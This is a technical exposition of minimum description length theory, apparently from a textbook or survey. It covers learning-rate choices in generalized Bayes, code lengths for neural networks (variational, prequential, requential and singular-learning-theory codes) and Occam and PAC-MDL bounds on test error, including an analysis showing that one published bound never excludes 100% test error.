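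Some methods cannot learn η in simple cases. One proposal is to choose η by a posterior predictive check, which tests whether the fitted hypotheses would generate data like those observed. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) analyzes this check for linear regression with normal noise. If the noise variance is known, the check gives the same result for every η. If the variance is unknown and has a standard reference prior, the result doesn't depend on the data, and neither does the choice of η.

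A Bayesian might prefer to keep η = 1 and choose a better prior. Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, examine this option for the noise level in classification. They study rules that output a weighting over a possibly continuous range of classifiers, and measure the error of a classifier drawn at random according to that weighting. One such rule has the same worst-case limits as two-part MDL. They prove that the limits for full Bayesian weighting can be at least as bad, but do not establish whether a growing λ restores consistency.

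In their analysis, a λ other than 1 amounts to a prior on the noise level that depends on the number of examples. With λ = 2 and 1,000 examples, this prior gives a noise level of 50% about 2^357 times as much weight as one of 10%, and this ratio grows exponentially with the number of examples. No prior fixed in advance has the same effect, because the data eventually outweigh it and the errors of λ = 1 return.

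### What happens to the code length

For λ > 1, the objective is still a code length. Each 2^(−λL(H)) is smaller than 2^(−L(H)), so the lengths λL(H) satisfy the Kraft inequality and describe a valid but wasteful code for the hypotheses. Li and colleagues use this to show that, for λ ≥ 1, the minimum has probability at most 2^(−c) of being c or more bits below the true source's code length, so a low score is still evidence of regularity.

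Weighting the hypothesis's length by λ raises the bound on regret relative to a listed hypothesis from L(H) to λL(H). With λ = √n and 10,000 examples, the bound for a hypothesis with a 20-bit name is 2,000 bits. This bound still grows more slowly than n, so the code remains universal for its list, but it loses that universality when λ = n.

For λ < 1 even the Kraft inequality can fail. If the codewords have lengths 1, 2, 3 and so on, halving these lengths gives a Kraft sum of 2.4. The score of 510 for 1,000 fair tosses is a saving of 490 bits. Under a real code, fair tosses would have a probability of at most 2^(−490) of saving that much, but at λ = 0.5 every sequence saves about that much or more, so a low score is not evidence of anything.

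The link between coding and forecasting also weakens. Grünwald and van Ommen note that if η differs from 1, the probability that the reweighted mixture gives to the next two items together is generally not the product of its successive forecasts for them. Predicting the data one item at a time then gives a different total from predicting them as a block, and there is no special reason to treat either total as the code length of the data.

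Finally, the weight depends on what the user wants the hypothesis for. Grünwald and van Ommen recommend standard Bayes, with η = 1, to anyone who cares about logarithmic loss, and the correction only for other tasks such as squared error. So for the same data and list, the right choice can be λ = 1 in a compressor and λ near √n in a classifier.

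## Measure the description length of a neural network

A neural network computes its output from an input and a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. In classification, the output is a probability for each possible label. The architecture, which determines how the weights combine, corresponds to a model class, and each setting of the weights is a hypothesis. Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the logarithmic loss on the training examples, so it shortens the second part of a two-part code but not the first, which can be very long.

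CIFAR-10, a standard test for image classifiers, has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. Suppose the sender and the receiver both have the photographs, but only the sender has the labels. A code that treats all ten labels as equally likely takes 50,000 × log₂ 10 ≈ 166,000 bits. Sending the weights of a million-weight network, at the usual 32 bits each, takes 32 million bits, not counting the bits needed to encode the labels. Yet such networks classify new photographs well, which suggests that they have found some regularity in the labels.

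However, a hypothesis needs only one short description, and listing the weights at full precision is a poor way to get one. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) measures how short a description several other codes give.

### Rounded weights

The most direct improvement is to use fewer bits for each weight. The sender and receiver share the inputs, the architecture and a code for a short list of allowed weight values.

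1. The sender trains the network.
2. The sender rounds each weight to an allowed value. Many methods also delete weights that have little effect and retrain the rest.
3. The sender transmits the rounded weights.
4. The sender encodes the labels with the probabilities that the rounded network gives them.

Rounding the weights involves the same trade-off as a grid of coin biases, but for networks it doesn't save enough bits. The best published compression of a CIFAR-10 network that Blier and Ollivier cite still took more than 14 million bits, 83 times as many as it takes to encode the labels without a network.

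A more drastic method lets the weights vary in only a few directions. The sender and receiver use a shared random seed to generate a starting point and k random directions, and the sender transmits k numbers, one for the distance to move along each direction. Blier and Ollivier calculate that 290 such numbers, or 9,280 bits, are enough for a network that correctly classifies 90% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST data set. But encoding the labels at that accuracy takes many more bits, since just identifying which 10% of the 60,000 training images the network gets wrong would take about 28,000.

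Codes of this kind also don't reflect how much a network has learned. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with billions of weights that has trained on only a few examples. The random seed and those examples would describe the network completely, but rounding or deleting its weights would not reveal this short description.

### Noisy weights and returned bits

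In 1993 Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp found a way to avoid using bits on unnecessary precision in the weights. The sender chooses a distribution β over settings of the weights instead of a single setting. The sender and receiver share the inputs, the architecture, a prior distribution α over the weights and the procedure the sender uses to calculate β from the labels.

1. The sender calculates β, which usually gives each weight its own mean and standard deviation.
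2. The sender draws one setting of the weights from β. The draw needs random bits, and the sender takes them from a second message that the receiver also wants.
3. The sender transmits these weights very precisely, in a code based on α.
4. The sender encodes the labels with the resulting network.
5. The receiver decodes the weights and the labels, repeats the calculation of β, and works out which random bits led from β to these weights. Those bits are the second message.

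Step 3 is expensive, but step 5 returns part of the cost. Apart from the digits of precision, which cancel, the sender pays −log₂ α(θ) bits for the weights θ and gets −log₂ β(θ) bits back. On average the weights therefore cost the relative entropy KL(β‖α), and the total is

KL(β‖α) + average over β of [−log₂ P_θ(labels)].

This is the variational code. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) classes it as a two-part code and uses the first term to measure a classifier's complexity.

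Suppose the prior for a weight is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05. If the weight has to be 0.05, give or take 0.005, describing it takes 3.3 bits. If an error of 0.05 is acceptable, it takes only 0.7 bits. If the weight doesn't matter at all, β can equal the prior, and describing the weight takes no bits. A network with a huge number of weights could therefore have a short description if most of them hardly matter.

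Blier and Ollivier also trained a network on MNIST images with random labels. Ordinary training can fit such labels perfectly, even though random labels can almost never be compressed much below the length of the uniform code. When they trained the network to minimize the variational code length, it settled at the length of the uniform code, and the weights contained no information. With the true labels, the total code length was well below that of the uniform code, and the weights accounted for about half of it.

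### Prequential coding in blocks

A prequential code never transmits the weights. Retraining a network after every label would take too long, so Blier and Ollivier divided the labels into blocks. The sender and receiver must share the inputs, the architecture, the initial weights, and the training algorithm with all its settings (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026, *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*). To reproduce every network exactly, the receiver also needs the same block boundaries, stopping rule and random seed as the sender.

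1. The sender encodes the first few labels with the uniform code.
2. Both sides train a network on all the labels sent so far.
3. The sender encodes the next block with this network's probabilities, and the receiver decodes it with the same network.
4. Both sides return to step 2, starting again from the initial weights.

For CIFAR-10, the first block had 10 labels and took 33 bits to encode. The network was then trained after 10, 20, 40 labels and so on up to 40,960, so 13 training runs were enough to encode all 50,000 labels. Using blocks makes the code somewhat longer than necessary, because the last label in a block is predicted by a network that was not trained on the others in that block.

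### The 2018 comparison

The table gives the code lengths in thousands of bits, with the accuracy of each network on new images.

| Code | MNIST | Accuracy | CIFAR-10 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform, no network | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| 32-bit weights | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Compressed weights | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Random directions | over 9.3 | 90% | over 92.8 | 70% |
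| Variational | 24.1 | 95.5% | 89.0 | 61.6% |
| Prequential, in blocks | 4.1 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

*The entries marked "over" count only the weights. For the variational code, Blier and Ollivier's main table prints 22.2 for MNIST and higher accuracies for both data sets.*

The prequential code used 0.07 bits per label on MNIST and 0.9 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.3 for the uniform code. It was about one-sixth as long as the variational code on MNIST and half as long on CIFAR-10, although variational training explicitly minimizes that code's length.

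Classical theory gave no reason to expect this, since in regular model classes all these codes have the same leading term, (d/2) log₂ n bits for d parameters and n observations. For a million weights and 50,000 labels, that term would be 7.8 million bits, so the formula does not apply to these networks.

Blier and Ollivier don't settle what causes the gap, but they suggest several possible reasons. The variational code is a substitute for the mixture code, which would require an integral over all weight settings. It is longer than the mixture code unless β is the exact Bayesian posterior. The optimizer may not have found the best β, and even the best β may approximate the posterior poorly, because β treats the weights as independent and the posterior may not. The mixture code might itself be longer than the prequential code. The prior is a less likely cause, since they tried several and got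 similar results.

The prequential code avoids the first two problems because it doesn't approximate a posterior. Its length depends only on how well each network predicts the next block, so anything that helps ordinary training generalize, such as stopping early or training on altered copies of the images, also shortens the code. On CIFAR-10, the network that gave the shortest prequential code had 13 convolutional layers, whereas the variational code was shortest with small networks that classified poorly.

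None of these totals includes the training recipe, which both sides already have. The recipe for the best CIFAR-10 network came from earlier work on the same data set, so it depends partly on the labels. A training script of 2,000 characters would add 16,000 bits, raising the total from 45,300 to 61,300, which is still far below 166,000.

The large network also showed the slow start that van Erven and colleagues had found with Markov chains. After about 1,000 labels, it encoded new labels in fewer bits on average than the uniform code did, but its total remained higher until about 5,000. Switching between networks from block to block reduced the CIFAR-10 total to 34,600 bits. Keeping a single architecture and choosing only how long to train it before each block gave almost the same total, 34,900 bits.

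### Later prequential codes

Most researchers who used prequential codes for networks in the following years kept the blocks. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, tested an alternative in which a single network keeps learning as the data arrive. They added the network's loss on each small batch of new examples to the code length, then used the batch to adjust one number that makes the network's probabilities more or less confident, and then updated the weights. Between batches, the network trained again on earlier examples so that it didn't forget them. On nearly all the image data sets they tried, this gave shorter codes than retraining from scratch with the same amount of computation. The best codes were far shorter than those previously published.

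One of their experiments shows that such a code can distinguish between networks with similar accuracy. They superimposed three handwritten digits as the red, green and blue parts of an image and used the red digit as the label. With 100,000 examples, networks that saw one, two or all three colours did about equally well on new images, but the code based on the red digit alone was about 430 bits shorter than the others. Most of that difference arose in the first 2,000 examples, while the other networks were still learning to ignore the irrelevant colours.

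*Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* (Li, Bornschein and Hutter, 2023) lets the code switch from one network to another at any item and proves a bound on the code's expected regret. The bound contains the variance ratio that lengthens plug-in codes under misspecification. The proof covers exponential families, which do not include neural networks.

### How much of the code belongs to the network

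A prequential code describes the labels and, indirectly, the final network, since the receiver ends up with both. To estimate the network's description length, one can subtract the labels' code length under the final network from the total code length. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) depicts this difference as the area between the loss curve and the final loss. If the loss averages 0.2 bits per item above its final value over a million items, the estimate is 200,000 bits.

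This subtraction is only a heuristic, because no part of the message is a code for the network alone. Yang and colleagues prove that, for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, the expected difference is an upper bound on a suitably defined description length of the weights.

Qiu and colleagues replace the heuristic with an actual code for the network, called requential coding. It works for networks that generate data, such as language models. The network to be described is the student. A second network, the teacher, learns from real data and stays with the sender. The sender and receiver share the student's initial weights, its training rule, the number and size of the training batches, and a random seed.

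1. The student generates a numbered series of candidate batches. The receiver can generate the same series from the seed.
2. The sender picks a candidate by a rule that makes the chosen batch a random draw from the teacher's distribution Q, even though the candidates come from the student's distribution P.
3. The sender transmits the number of the chosen candidate.
4. Both sides train the student on that batch and return to step 1.

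Step 3 takes about KL(Q‖P) bits, plus a small overhead. Suppose the student is still a fair coin, the teacher has a bias of 0.7, and a batch contains 10,000 tosses. A prequential code would use 10,000 bits for the batch, while requential coding needs only about 1,200 because the student can be trained on any typical sequence from the teacher. Once student and teacher agree, further batches add almost no bits to the requential code, whereas a prequential code still has to encode the randomness in the data.

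With language and image models of 100 million weights, trained on 2 billion tokens (words, word fragments, characters or pixels), the number of bits per token was 10 to 100 times lower than with prequential coding. The full prequential code was longer than a list of the weights at 32 bits each. In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues compared networks of different sizes at the same loss. The larger networks had shorter codes, which is the opposite of how counting weights would rank them.

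The method has limits. It describes the student, which only imitates the teacher, and one has to repeat the training to calculate the length. To send the batch of tosses above, the sender would have to search through roughly 2^1,187 candidates, so in practice people either calculate the length without sending anything or use much smaller batches, which make the code longer. The length also never decreases during training, even if the student forgets some of what it learned.

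### Price a hypothesis by volume

These codes avoid encoding the weights by describing the training instead. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) return to the two-part code and ask how long its first part has to be. The standard expansion assumes that different parameter values give different distributions, but in a network many settings of the weights give nearly the same function. Such a class is called singular. The determinant of its Fisher information can be zero, so the expansion fails.

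Their code names a distribution instead of an exact setting of the weights. The two sides share a finite list of distributions such that every network in the class is within a relative entropy of ε of one of them. The codeword for a listed distribution p has length

log₂ [volume of all weight settings / volume of the settings within ε of p].

A function that many settings produce therefore gets a short codeword. This deliberately departs from Jeffreys' prior, which spreads weight evenly over distinguishable hypotheses. With n items, the right tolerance is of order 1/n, which corresponds to the 1/√n spacing of a parameter grid.

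Two weights, a and b, each between −1 and 1, are enough to show the effect. Suppose the best setting has zero loss, and let ε = 1/n.

| Loss per item | Settings that fit well | Bits, n = 10,000 | Bits, n = 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a² + b² | A small disc | 13.6 | 20.3 |
| a² | A strip, with b free | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| a²b² | A cross, with a or b near 0 | 4.2 | 7.0 |

The last row describes a two-layer network that multiplies its input by a and then by b. The correct output is always zero, so if either weight is close to zero, the other can have almost any value. All three classes have two parameters, but the first parts of their codes differ in length by a factor of about three.

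A theorem from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed from algebraic geometry, gives the general rule. As ε shrinks, the volume of good settings is proportional to ε^ρ (−ln ε)^(m − 1), where ρ is the learning coefficient and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. (Most papers write ρ as a different Greek letter.) Urdshals and colleagues use it to prove that their two-part code has a redundancy of

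ρ log₂ n − (m − 1) log₂ log₂ n

plus a bounded term. In regular classes with d parameters, ρ is d/2 and the familiar formula returns. In singular classes ρ can be much smaller, and it depends on the source. In the table it is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip and the cross. The cross also has m = 2, which explains its slightly slower growth.

The theorem assumes that the data are drawn independently from a source in the class. The tokens in a text are not independent, so for language models each long chunk of text is treated as one item.

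### Compressing the Pythia models

The same reasoning suggests that a trained network can be rounded coarsely if good settings fill a large volume around it. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from many stages of training, using models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each copy, they estimated the learning coefficient near the trained weights by letting the weights drift at random and recording how much the loss rose. They then looked for the coarsest rounding that raised the loss by no more than 0.5.

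Copies with a larger estimated coefficient needed finer rounding. Within each model, this relation was close to a straight line over a wide range of training stages, with an R² of at least 0.98, although the fits leave out some copies. The relation was looser for other forms of compression. When weight matrices were replaced with products of smaller ones, models with a larger coefficient mostly tolerated less compression, but this trend levelled off late in training in the largest model. Models with a larger coefficient also mostly tolerated less noise when it was proportional to each weight, while noise of a fixed size gave no simple pattern. Removing attention heads, components of these networks, gave results too irregular to compare.

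The estimated coefficient and the precision that rounding requires both mostly rise during training, so they would be correlated even without a direct link. This may explain part of the close fit. Plotting the required precision against the training step gives similar curves.

The estimates are also doubtful as absolute values, since they are in the hundreds even for models with billions of weights. With a coefficient of 300 and a billion items, the leading term would be about 9,000 bits, or roughly one kilobyte for an entire language model. By comparison, requential codes for language models come to around one bit per weight. Urdshals and colleagues call their values unrealistic and sensitive to the estimator's settings, so they compare only copies of the same model with the same settings.

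### A universal objective for transformers

Rounding shortens the description of weights that need little precision, and a variational code with a simple prior shortens the description of weights that stay close to that prior. A network could contain other regularities that neither code can exploit. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) look for a training objective that can exploit any regularity. They work with transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

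Their benchmark is the ideal two-part code, which is based on shortest programs. On any data, it is at most a constant longer than any other two-part code. A transformer of fixed size cannot run every program, so they consider a family of codes for increasingly large transformers. The family is asymptotically optimal if its minimum code length exceeds that of the ideal code by at most a constant, when the ideal code is restricted to programs that finish within the transformer's time and memory.

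The proof that such a family exists uses weights that make a transformer simulate a universal Turing machine. Most of the weights are fixed and act as an interpreter. The program is stored in extra inputs placed before the real one, and the prior gives these inputs a code length equal to the program's length. More layers allow more steps of computation, and more extra inputs allow more memory.

That prior is useless for training because it rules out every other setting of the weights. Shaw and colleagues therefore also construct a variational code that ordinary gradient methods can optimize. Its prior is a mixture of several normal distributions, shared by many weights, so weights that cluster around a few values have a shorter description. All layers use the same weights, so extra computing time adds nothing to the description. Unused program memory keeps its prior distribution and also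 adds nothing, like the unimportant weights in Hinton and van Camp's scheme. Shaw and colleagues prove that this objective is asymptotically optimal too.

The task in the experiment was to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Transformers easily fit the training examples but often fail on longer strings. Shaw and colleagues compared randomly initialized networks with one that started from weights they had constructed by hand.

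| Start | Objective | Bits for the weights | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on longer strings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Fit only | – | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Variational code | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| By hand | Variational code | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The objective strongly favours the solution that generalizes, which is about 3,000 times shorter than the one training found, so the failure is in the search. In a smaller network on an even simpler task, the mixture prior collapsed into a single broad peak during training, so weights no longer saved bits by clustering. The hand-built solution used several narrow peaks.

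The theory does not help with this, because it describes only the minimum of the objective, and only up to a constant that can dominate on small data sets.

### Learnable and random information

A two-part code splits the description into a hypothesis and what remains unpredictable under it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use this split to measure how much there is to learn in a data source. They consider all programs that can generate data and calculate their probabilities within a time limit T, and choose the program P with the smallest value of

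length of P + average of [−log₂ P(x)] over data x from the source.

The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the source, and the second term is its time-bounded entropy. Fair coin tosses have an epiplexity close to zero, because a very short program can assign every sequence the same probability, but their entropy is as large as possible. A source that repeats one simple pattern has low epiplexity and low entropy.

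The time limit matters for pseudorandom numbers, which a short program computes from a short random seed. With unlimited time, a program could recover the seed and predict the rest of the sequence, so the sequence contains little more information than the seed. If secure generators exist, as cryptographers assume, no program can do this in a reasonable time. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output then has almost maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

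Nobody can search through all programs, so they search among trained networks. For each budget of computation, they vary the size of the network and the amount of training data to find the shortest total. The trained network's loss on new data gives the entropy. They estimate the epiplexity with either a prequential code, which gives it as the area under the loss curve and above the final loss, or a requential code. The prequential estimate is easier to obtain but usually several times larger, and it has no guarantee because it subtracts one upper bound from another. The two methods mostly ranked the data sets in the same order. Qiu and colleagues later used requential codes and found more learnable information in text than in images, and very little in random strings.

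Finzi and colleagues also applied the method to cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that change in steps according to their neighbours. Networks had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, they quickly learned to predict the result, and the estimated entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so the estimated entropy was at its maximum and the epiplexity was close to zero. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly, which gave a high epiplexity and a moderate entropy.

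These values reflect the networks more than the definition. A short program that applies the rule needs 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates per row, a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train and run the networks. It predicts every row perfectly within the same time limit, so all three rules should have almost no entropy and a very small epiplexity. Gradient training did not find this program for rule 30, just as it did not find the 870-bit solution for counting 1s.

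## Turn a code length into a claim about test error

A description length is computed from data someone already has, but the user of a classifier wants to know how often it will be wrong on new examples. The Occam bound is the simplest link between description length and this error rate, and it combines the Kraft inequality with a fact about coin tosses.

### A classifier with a short name

Let e be a classifier's test error, the probability that it is wrong on a new example. If someone picks the classifier before drawing n training examples, it errs on each one independently with probability e. By Hoeffding's inequality, its error rate on those examples falls short of e by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²).

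A learning algorithm picks its classifier after seeing the examples, so the guarantee has to hold for every classifier it might pick.

1. Before seeing the data, give each classifier c a codeword of L(c) bits.
2. Choose an acceptable probability of failure, δ, and allot the share δ × 2^(−L(c)) to classifier c.
3. Set exp(−2nt²) equal to that share and solve for t.
4. Add up the shares. By the Kraft inequality, they total at most δ.

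With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier on the list then satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √[(L(c) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)].

For a classifier with a 1,000-bit name, 100,000 examples and 95% confidence, the square root is √(696.1/200,000) ≈ 0.059, so the test error exceeds the training error by at most about 5.9 percentage points. For a single classifier chosen in advance, which needs no name, the margin would be 0.4 points.

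A decision tree that asks ten yes/no questions in a fixed order has 1,024 leaves, and one bit per leaf is enough to state the labels. Stating the depth takes another 11 bits, which gives a total of 1,035 bits and a margin of 6.0 points. Each further question doubles the number of leaves, which multiplies the margin by about 1.4.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a wider margin than necessary when errors are rare, because the observed error rate then varies less. A sharper version replaces the margin in steps 3 and 4 with a limit of (L(c) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n nats on the relative entropy between the training and test error rates. For the 1,000-bit classifier, this gives the following limits on the test error.

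| Training error | Limit from Hoeffding's inequality | Sharper limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 5.9% | 0.69% |
| 1% | 6.9% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 15.9% | 13.9% |

Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, proves that nobody can improve the Occam bound without extra information. One can see why by imagining 2^1000 classifiers that each have a test error of 0.69% and make their errors independently. Each gets all 100,000 training examples right with probability about 2^(−1000), so there is a good chance that at least one does. Real classifiers on a list usually resemble each other, and a better bound can use that similarity.

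The bound assumes that the training examples and the new ones are independent draws from the same source. Langford calls independence the only unverifiable assumption he makes. In his running example, a rain forecast, independence is only an approximation, and it is a better one when the days are far apart. The bound doesn't require the list to contain a good classifier, the labels to follow any rule, or the algorithm to minimize anything.

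### Why the code has to come first

Suppose 100,000 different inputs have random yes/no labels. After seeing the labels, someone stores them in a lookup table and gives the table the one-bit codeword "0". The training error is zero, so the formula would give an upper bound of 0.4% on the test error, but the true test error is 50%. Step 2 fails because the table's large share of δ was chosen using the same labels that determine its training error.

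A code fixed in advance needs about 100,000 bits for nearly all of the 2^100,000 possible tables. The resulting margin of 59 points is valid but too large to be useful. The code can be designed using some of the examples, as long as the bound counts only the others.

The same arithmetic explains why the bound gives no useful limit for most networks if their weights are listed one by one. A million weights at 32 bits each, trained on 50,000 images, give a margin of 1,490 percentage points. Bringing it below 50 would take 44 million images. The code that moves a network along 290 random directions takes only 9,280 bits. With the 60,000 MNIST training images and a training error of 10%, the sharper formula limits the test error to 29%. This limit is loose, but it is well below the 90% error of guessing among ten digits at random.

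### Short codes for the labels alone

The bound depends on the number of bits needed to specify the classifier. A short code for the training labels may not involve a classifier at all. For example, if someone sorts the examples so that all 50,000 negative ones come first, a few words can describe every training label by position, but that description gives no label to a new example.

Even when the code names a classifier, the one with the shortest total length may not have the lowest test error. A two-part code gives a bit used to name the classifier the same weight as a bit used to correct its errors, and this equal weighting makes standard MDL inconsistent at λ = 1 in the worst cases that Zhu and Srebro analyse. In Grünwald and Langford's problem with 1,000 examples, the lucky classifier has a shorter total than the good one, but Hoeffding's version of the Occam bound limits the lucky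 classifier's test error to 38% and the good one's to 15%.

*PAC-MDL Bounds* (Blum and Langford, 2003) uses a message that only has to convey labels. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual name for this type of guarantee.) The sender knows the labels of a pool of examples, and the receiver has the same examples without labels. The message must produce a label for every example in the pool. A random split then assigns m of the examples to training and n to testing.

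The proof needs no source distribution, only the split. Suppose a message gets a + b labels in the pool wrong. The probability that b or more of these errors land in the test set is

Bucket(m, n, a, b) = Σ (n choose t)(m choose a + b − t) / (m + n choose a + b), for t from b to a + b.

A message σ with prior weight P(σ), such as 2^(−length), gets δP(σ) of the total failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every message σ with *a* errors on the training set has at most *b* errors on the test set, where *b* is the largest number for which the Bucket value is at least δP(σ).

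With equal numbers of training and test examples, each error is about equally likely to fall in either set, so the probability that all b errors fall in the test set is roughly 2^(−b). Therefore, with 95% confidence, a 1,000-bit message that labels 100,000 training examples perfectly makes at most 1,000 errors on 100,000 test examples.

The class of classifiers can be infinite, because classifiers that label the whole pool identically can share a message. For example, if a classifier labels every point above a threshold on a line positive, there are infinitely many thresholds but only 200,001 ways to label a pool of 200,000 points. Specifying one of these labelings takes 17.6 bits, and a threshold with no training errors then makes at most 21 errors on the test set. This guarantee covers only the test examples in the pool. Blum and Langford use this game to unify several standard bounds.

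### The index of resolvability

Not every hypothesis is a classifier. When a two-part code selects a probability distribution, one wants to know how close that distribution is to the source. Barron and Cover's theorem of 1991 answers this with a quantity they called the index of resolvability:

min over listed H of [L(H)/n + D(S‖H)],

where D(S‖H) is the relative entropy between the source S and hypothesis H, in bits per item. It is an upper limit on the two-part code's redundancy per item. Barron and Cover showed that the distance between the selected distribution and the source shrinks at least as fast as this index.

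The proof is short if the penalty weight λ is 2. Let A(H) be the sum of √(S(x) P_H(x)) over all possible values x of a single item. A(H) is 1 if the distributions S and P_H agree and smaller otherwise.

1. For a fixed H, the average of √(P_H(data)/S(data)) over data from S is A(H)^n, because the items are independent.
2. Dividing by A(H)^n gives a ratio with average 1. Weighting the ratios by 2^(−L(H)) and adding them up gives a sum whose average is at most 1, by the Kraft inequality.
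3. The selected hypothesis contributes one term to this sum. Taking logarithms shows that the average of −2n log₂ A(selected) is at most the average of its score, 2L(H) − log₂ P_H(data), plus log₂ S(data).
4. The selected hypothesis has the lowest score on every data set, so any fixed H can replace it on the right-hand side without lowering the value.

Hence

average of −2 log₂ A(selected) ≤ min over listed H of [2L(H)/n + D(S‖H)].

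For the nine coins with biases 0.1 to 0.9 and a source with bias 0.7, the right-hand side is 0.063 bits after 100 tosses, a loose limit that corresponds to confusing 0.7 with 0.87. After 10,000 tosses, it corresponds to confusing 0.7 with 0.72. No other bias on the list is that close, so the method must nearly always select the right coin. In a smooth class with k parameters and a suitable grid, the index is about (k/2) log₂ n / n.

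The theorem requires independent items from one source, a code fixed in advance, and either λ above 1 or the equivalent stricter version of the Kraft inequality. The source doesn't have to be on the list, but if it isn't, the index is at least the relative entropy to the nearest hypothesis, and a classifier that is far from optimal may lie within that distance. The theorem is therefore compatible with the classification problems on which MDL fails even at λ = 2.

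### From regret to expected loss

A prequential code doesn't specify a hypothesis, so neither of these bounds applies to it. But its forecast of item i uses only the earlier items. If the items are independent draws from one source, item i is as new to the forecaster as any future item, so the expected loss on item i equals the forecaster's expected loss on new data at that stage. The expected code length for n items is the sum of these losses, which is n times the average test loss of the n successive forecasters.

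To get a single predictor, one averages their probabilities for the next item. Logarithmic loss is convex, which means that the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses. Comparing with any fixed hypothesis in the class gives

expected excess loss of the averaged forecaster ≤ expected regret / n.

Picking one of the n forecasters at random has the same guarantee on average and works for losses that aren't convex.

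For 100 tosses of a coin, the Jeffreys mixture has a regret of at most 4.15 bits, so the averaged forecaster loses at most 0.042 bits per toss more than the best coin. The forecaster based on all 100 tosses typically loses about 0.007 bits per toss more than the best coin. The bound is larger because the average includes early forecasts based on hardly any data.

This route doesn't require the source to be in the class, and it doesn't need a countable list. However, its guarantee holds only in expectation, so one good run could be luck. The guarantee also covers only the averaged forecaster, and extending it to the final one requires assuming that more training data never increases the expected loss.

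With neural networks, one can use the code length without subtracting anything. Every wrong prediction adds at least one bit to the code length, as with the Bayesian vote of classifiers, so the error rate can't exceed the loss in bits per label. Blier and Ollivier's block code for MNIST used 0.068 bits per label, which suggests an error rate of at most about 6.8% for the averaged network. Their final network had an error rate of 0.5%. On CIFAR-10, the code used 0.91 bits per label, so the bound is 91%, which is higher than the error rate from guessing. Both bounds rely on taking the length of a single run as the expected length, and on nobody having tuned the training recipe on the same images.

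### Regret as the description length of a network

Yang and colleagues try to apply the Occam-style argument to the final network. They start from the usual estimate of a network's description length, which is the prequential code length minus the labels' code length under the final network. They call this difference the regret. To turn it into a claim about test error, they relate the regret to a code for the trained weights and use that code's length in the PAC-MDL bound.

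Their code for the weights comes from the training algorithm. For given inputs, random labels from the source lead to random weights, and T denotes the joint distribution of labels and weights that results. Weights that training produces often get short codewords. If training is deterministic, the theorem states that

expected regret ≥ expected value of −log₂ T(weights | inputs).

If training uses randomness, the right-hand side is the information that the weights carry about the labels. This is the code length of the weights minus the random bits that the receiver recovers, as in Hinton and van Camp's scheme.

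The theorem needs what they call the interpolation-genericity condition. The probability that the final network gives to the training labels must be at least

T(labels | inputs, weights),

the probability that someone could give them who knew the inputs, the final weights and the distribution T. Given this condition, the proof is one application of Bayes' rule. It turns the second probability into a ratio that contains T(weights | inputs), and the remaining terms have an expected value of zero or more.

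Yang and colleagues expect the condition to hold when a network fits its labels well and many different sets of labels would have led to the same weights. It fails if the network underfits, or if the weights almost determine the labels. They can't check it directly, because nobody can calculate T for a real network.

The second kind of failure looks serious. With millions of weights, changing a single training label will usually change some digit of some weight. The weights would then identify the labels almost exactly, and the condition would require the network to give the training labels a probability close to 1. The theorem would also lose most of its content, because the description length of the weights would equal the entropy of the labels, and every code for the labels is at least that long on average.

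### The price of naming the split

The PAC-MDL bound requires a code that doesn't depend on the split, but T depends on which inputs are in the training set. Yang and colleagues solve this by letting the message name the split as well as the weights. There are N = (m + n choose m) possible splits, all with equal weight. For deterministic training, a training errors and an expected regret of R bits, their bound on the number of test errors is the largest b for which

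Bucket(m, n, a, b) ≥ (δ / 2N) × 2^(−2R/δ).

One can test this bound by asking whether it ever excludes b = n, the case in which every test label is wrong. Only one term of the Bucket sum is then different from zero, and it simplifies to

Bucket(m, n, a, n) = (a + n choose n) / N.

This is at least 1/N, while the right-hand side of the condition is at most δ/2N, so b = n always qualifies, whatever the number of training errors, the confidence level or the regret. The bound as printed in October 2026 therefore never excludes a test error of 100%.

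A pool of five examples shows the reason. There are ten ways to choose two of them for the test set, so naming the split uses a weight of 1/10. If a network labels the three training examples correctly and the other two wrongly, the chance that a random split would have put both errors in the test set is also 1/10. Naming the split therefore uses up all the bits of surprise that even the worst result could provide. For 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, naming the split takes about 39,000 bits.

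The version for randomized training has the same defect. With those numbers of images, once the message reaches about 13,200 bits, the bound allows a perfect training score with no correct test labels. This version also adds the 39,000 bits for the split.

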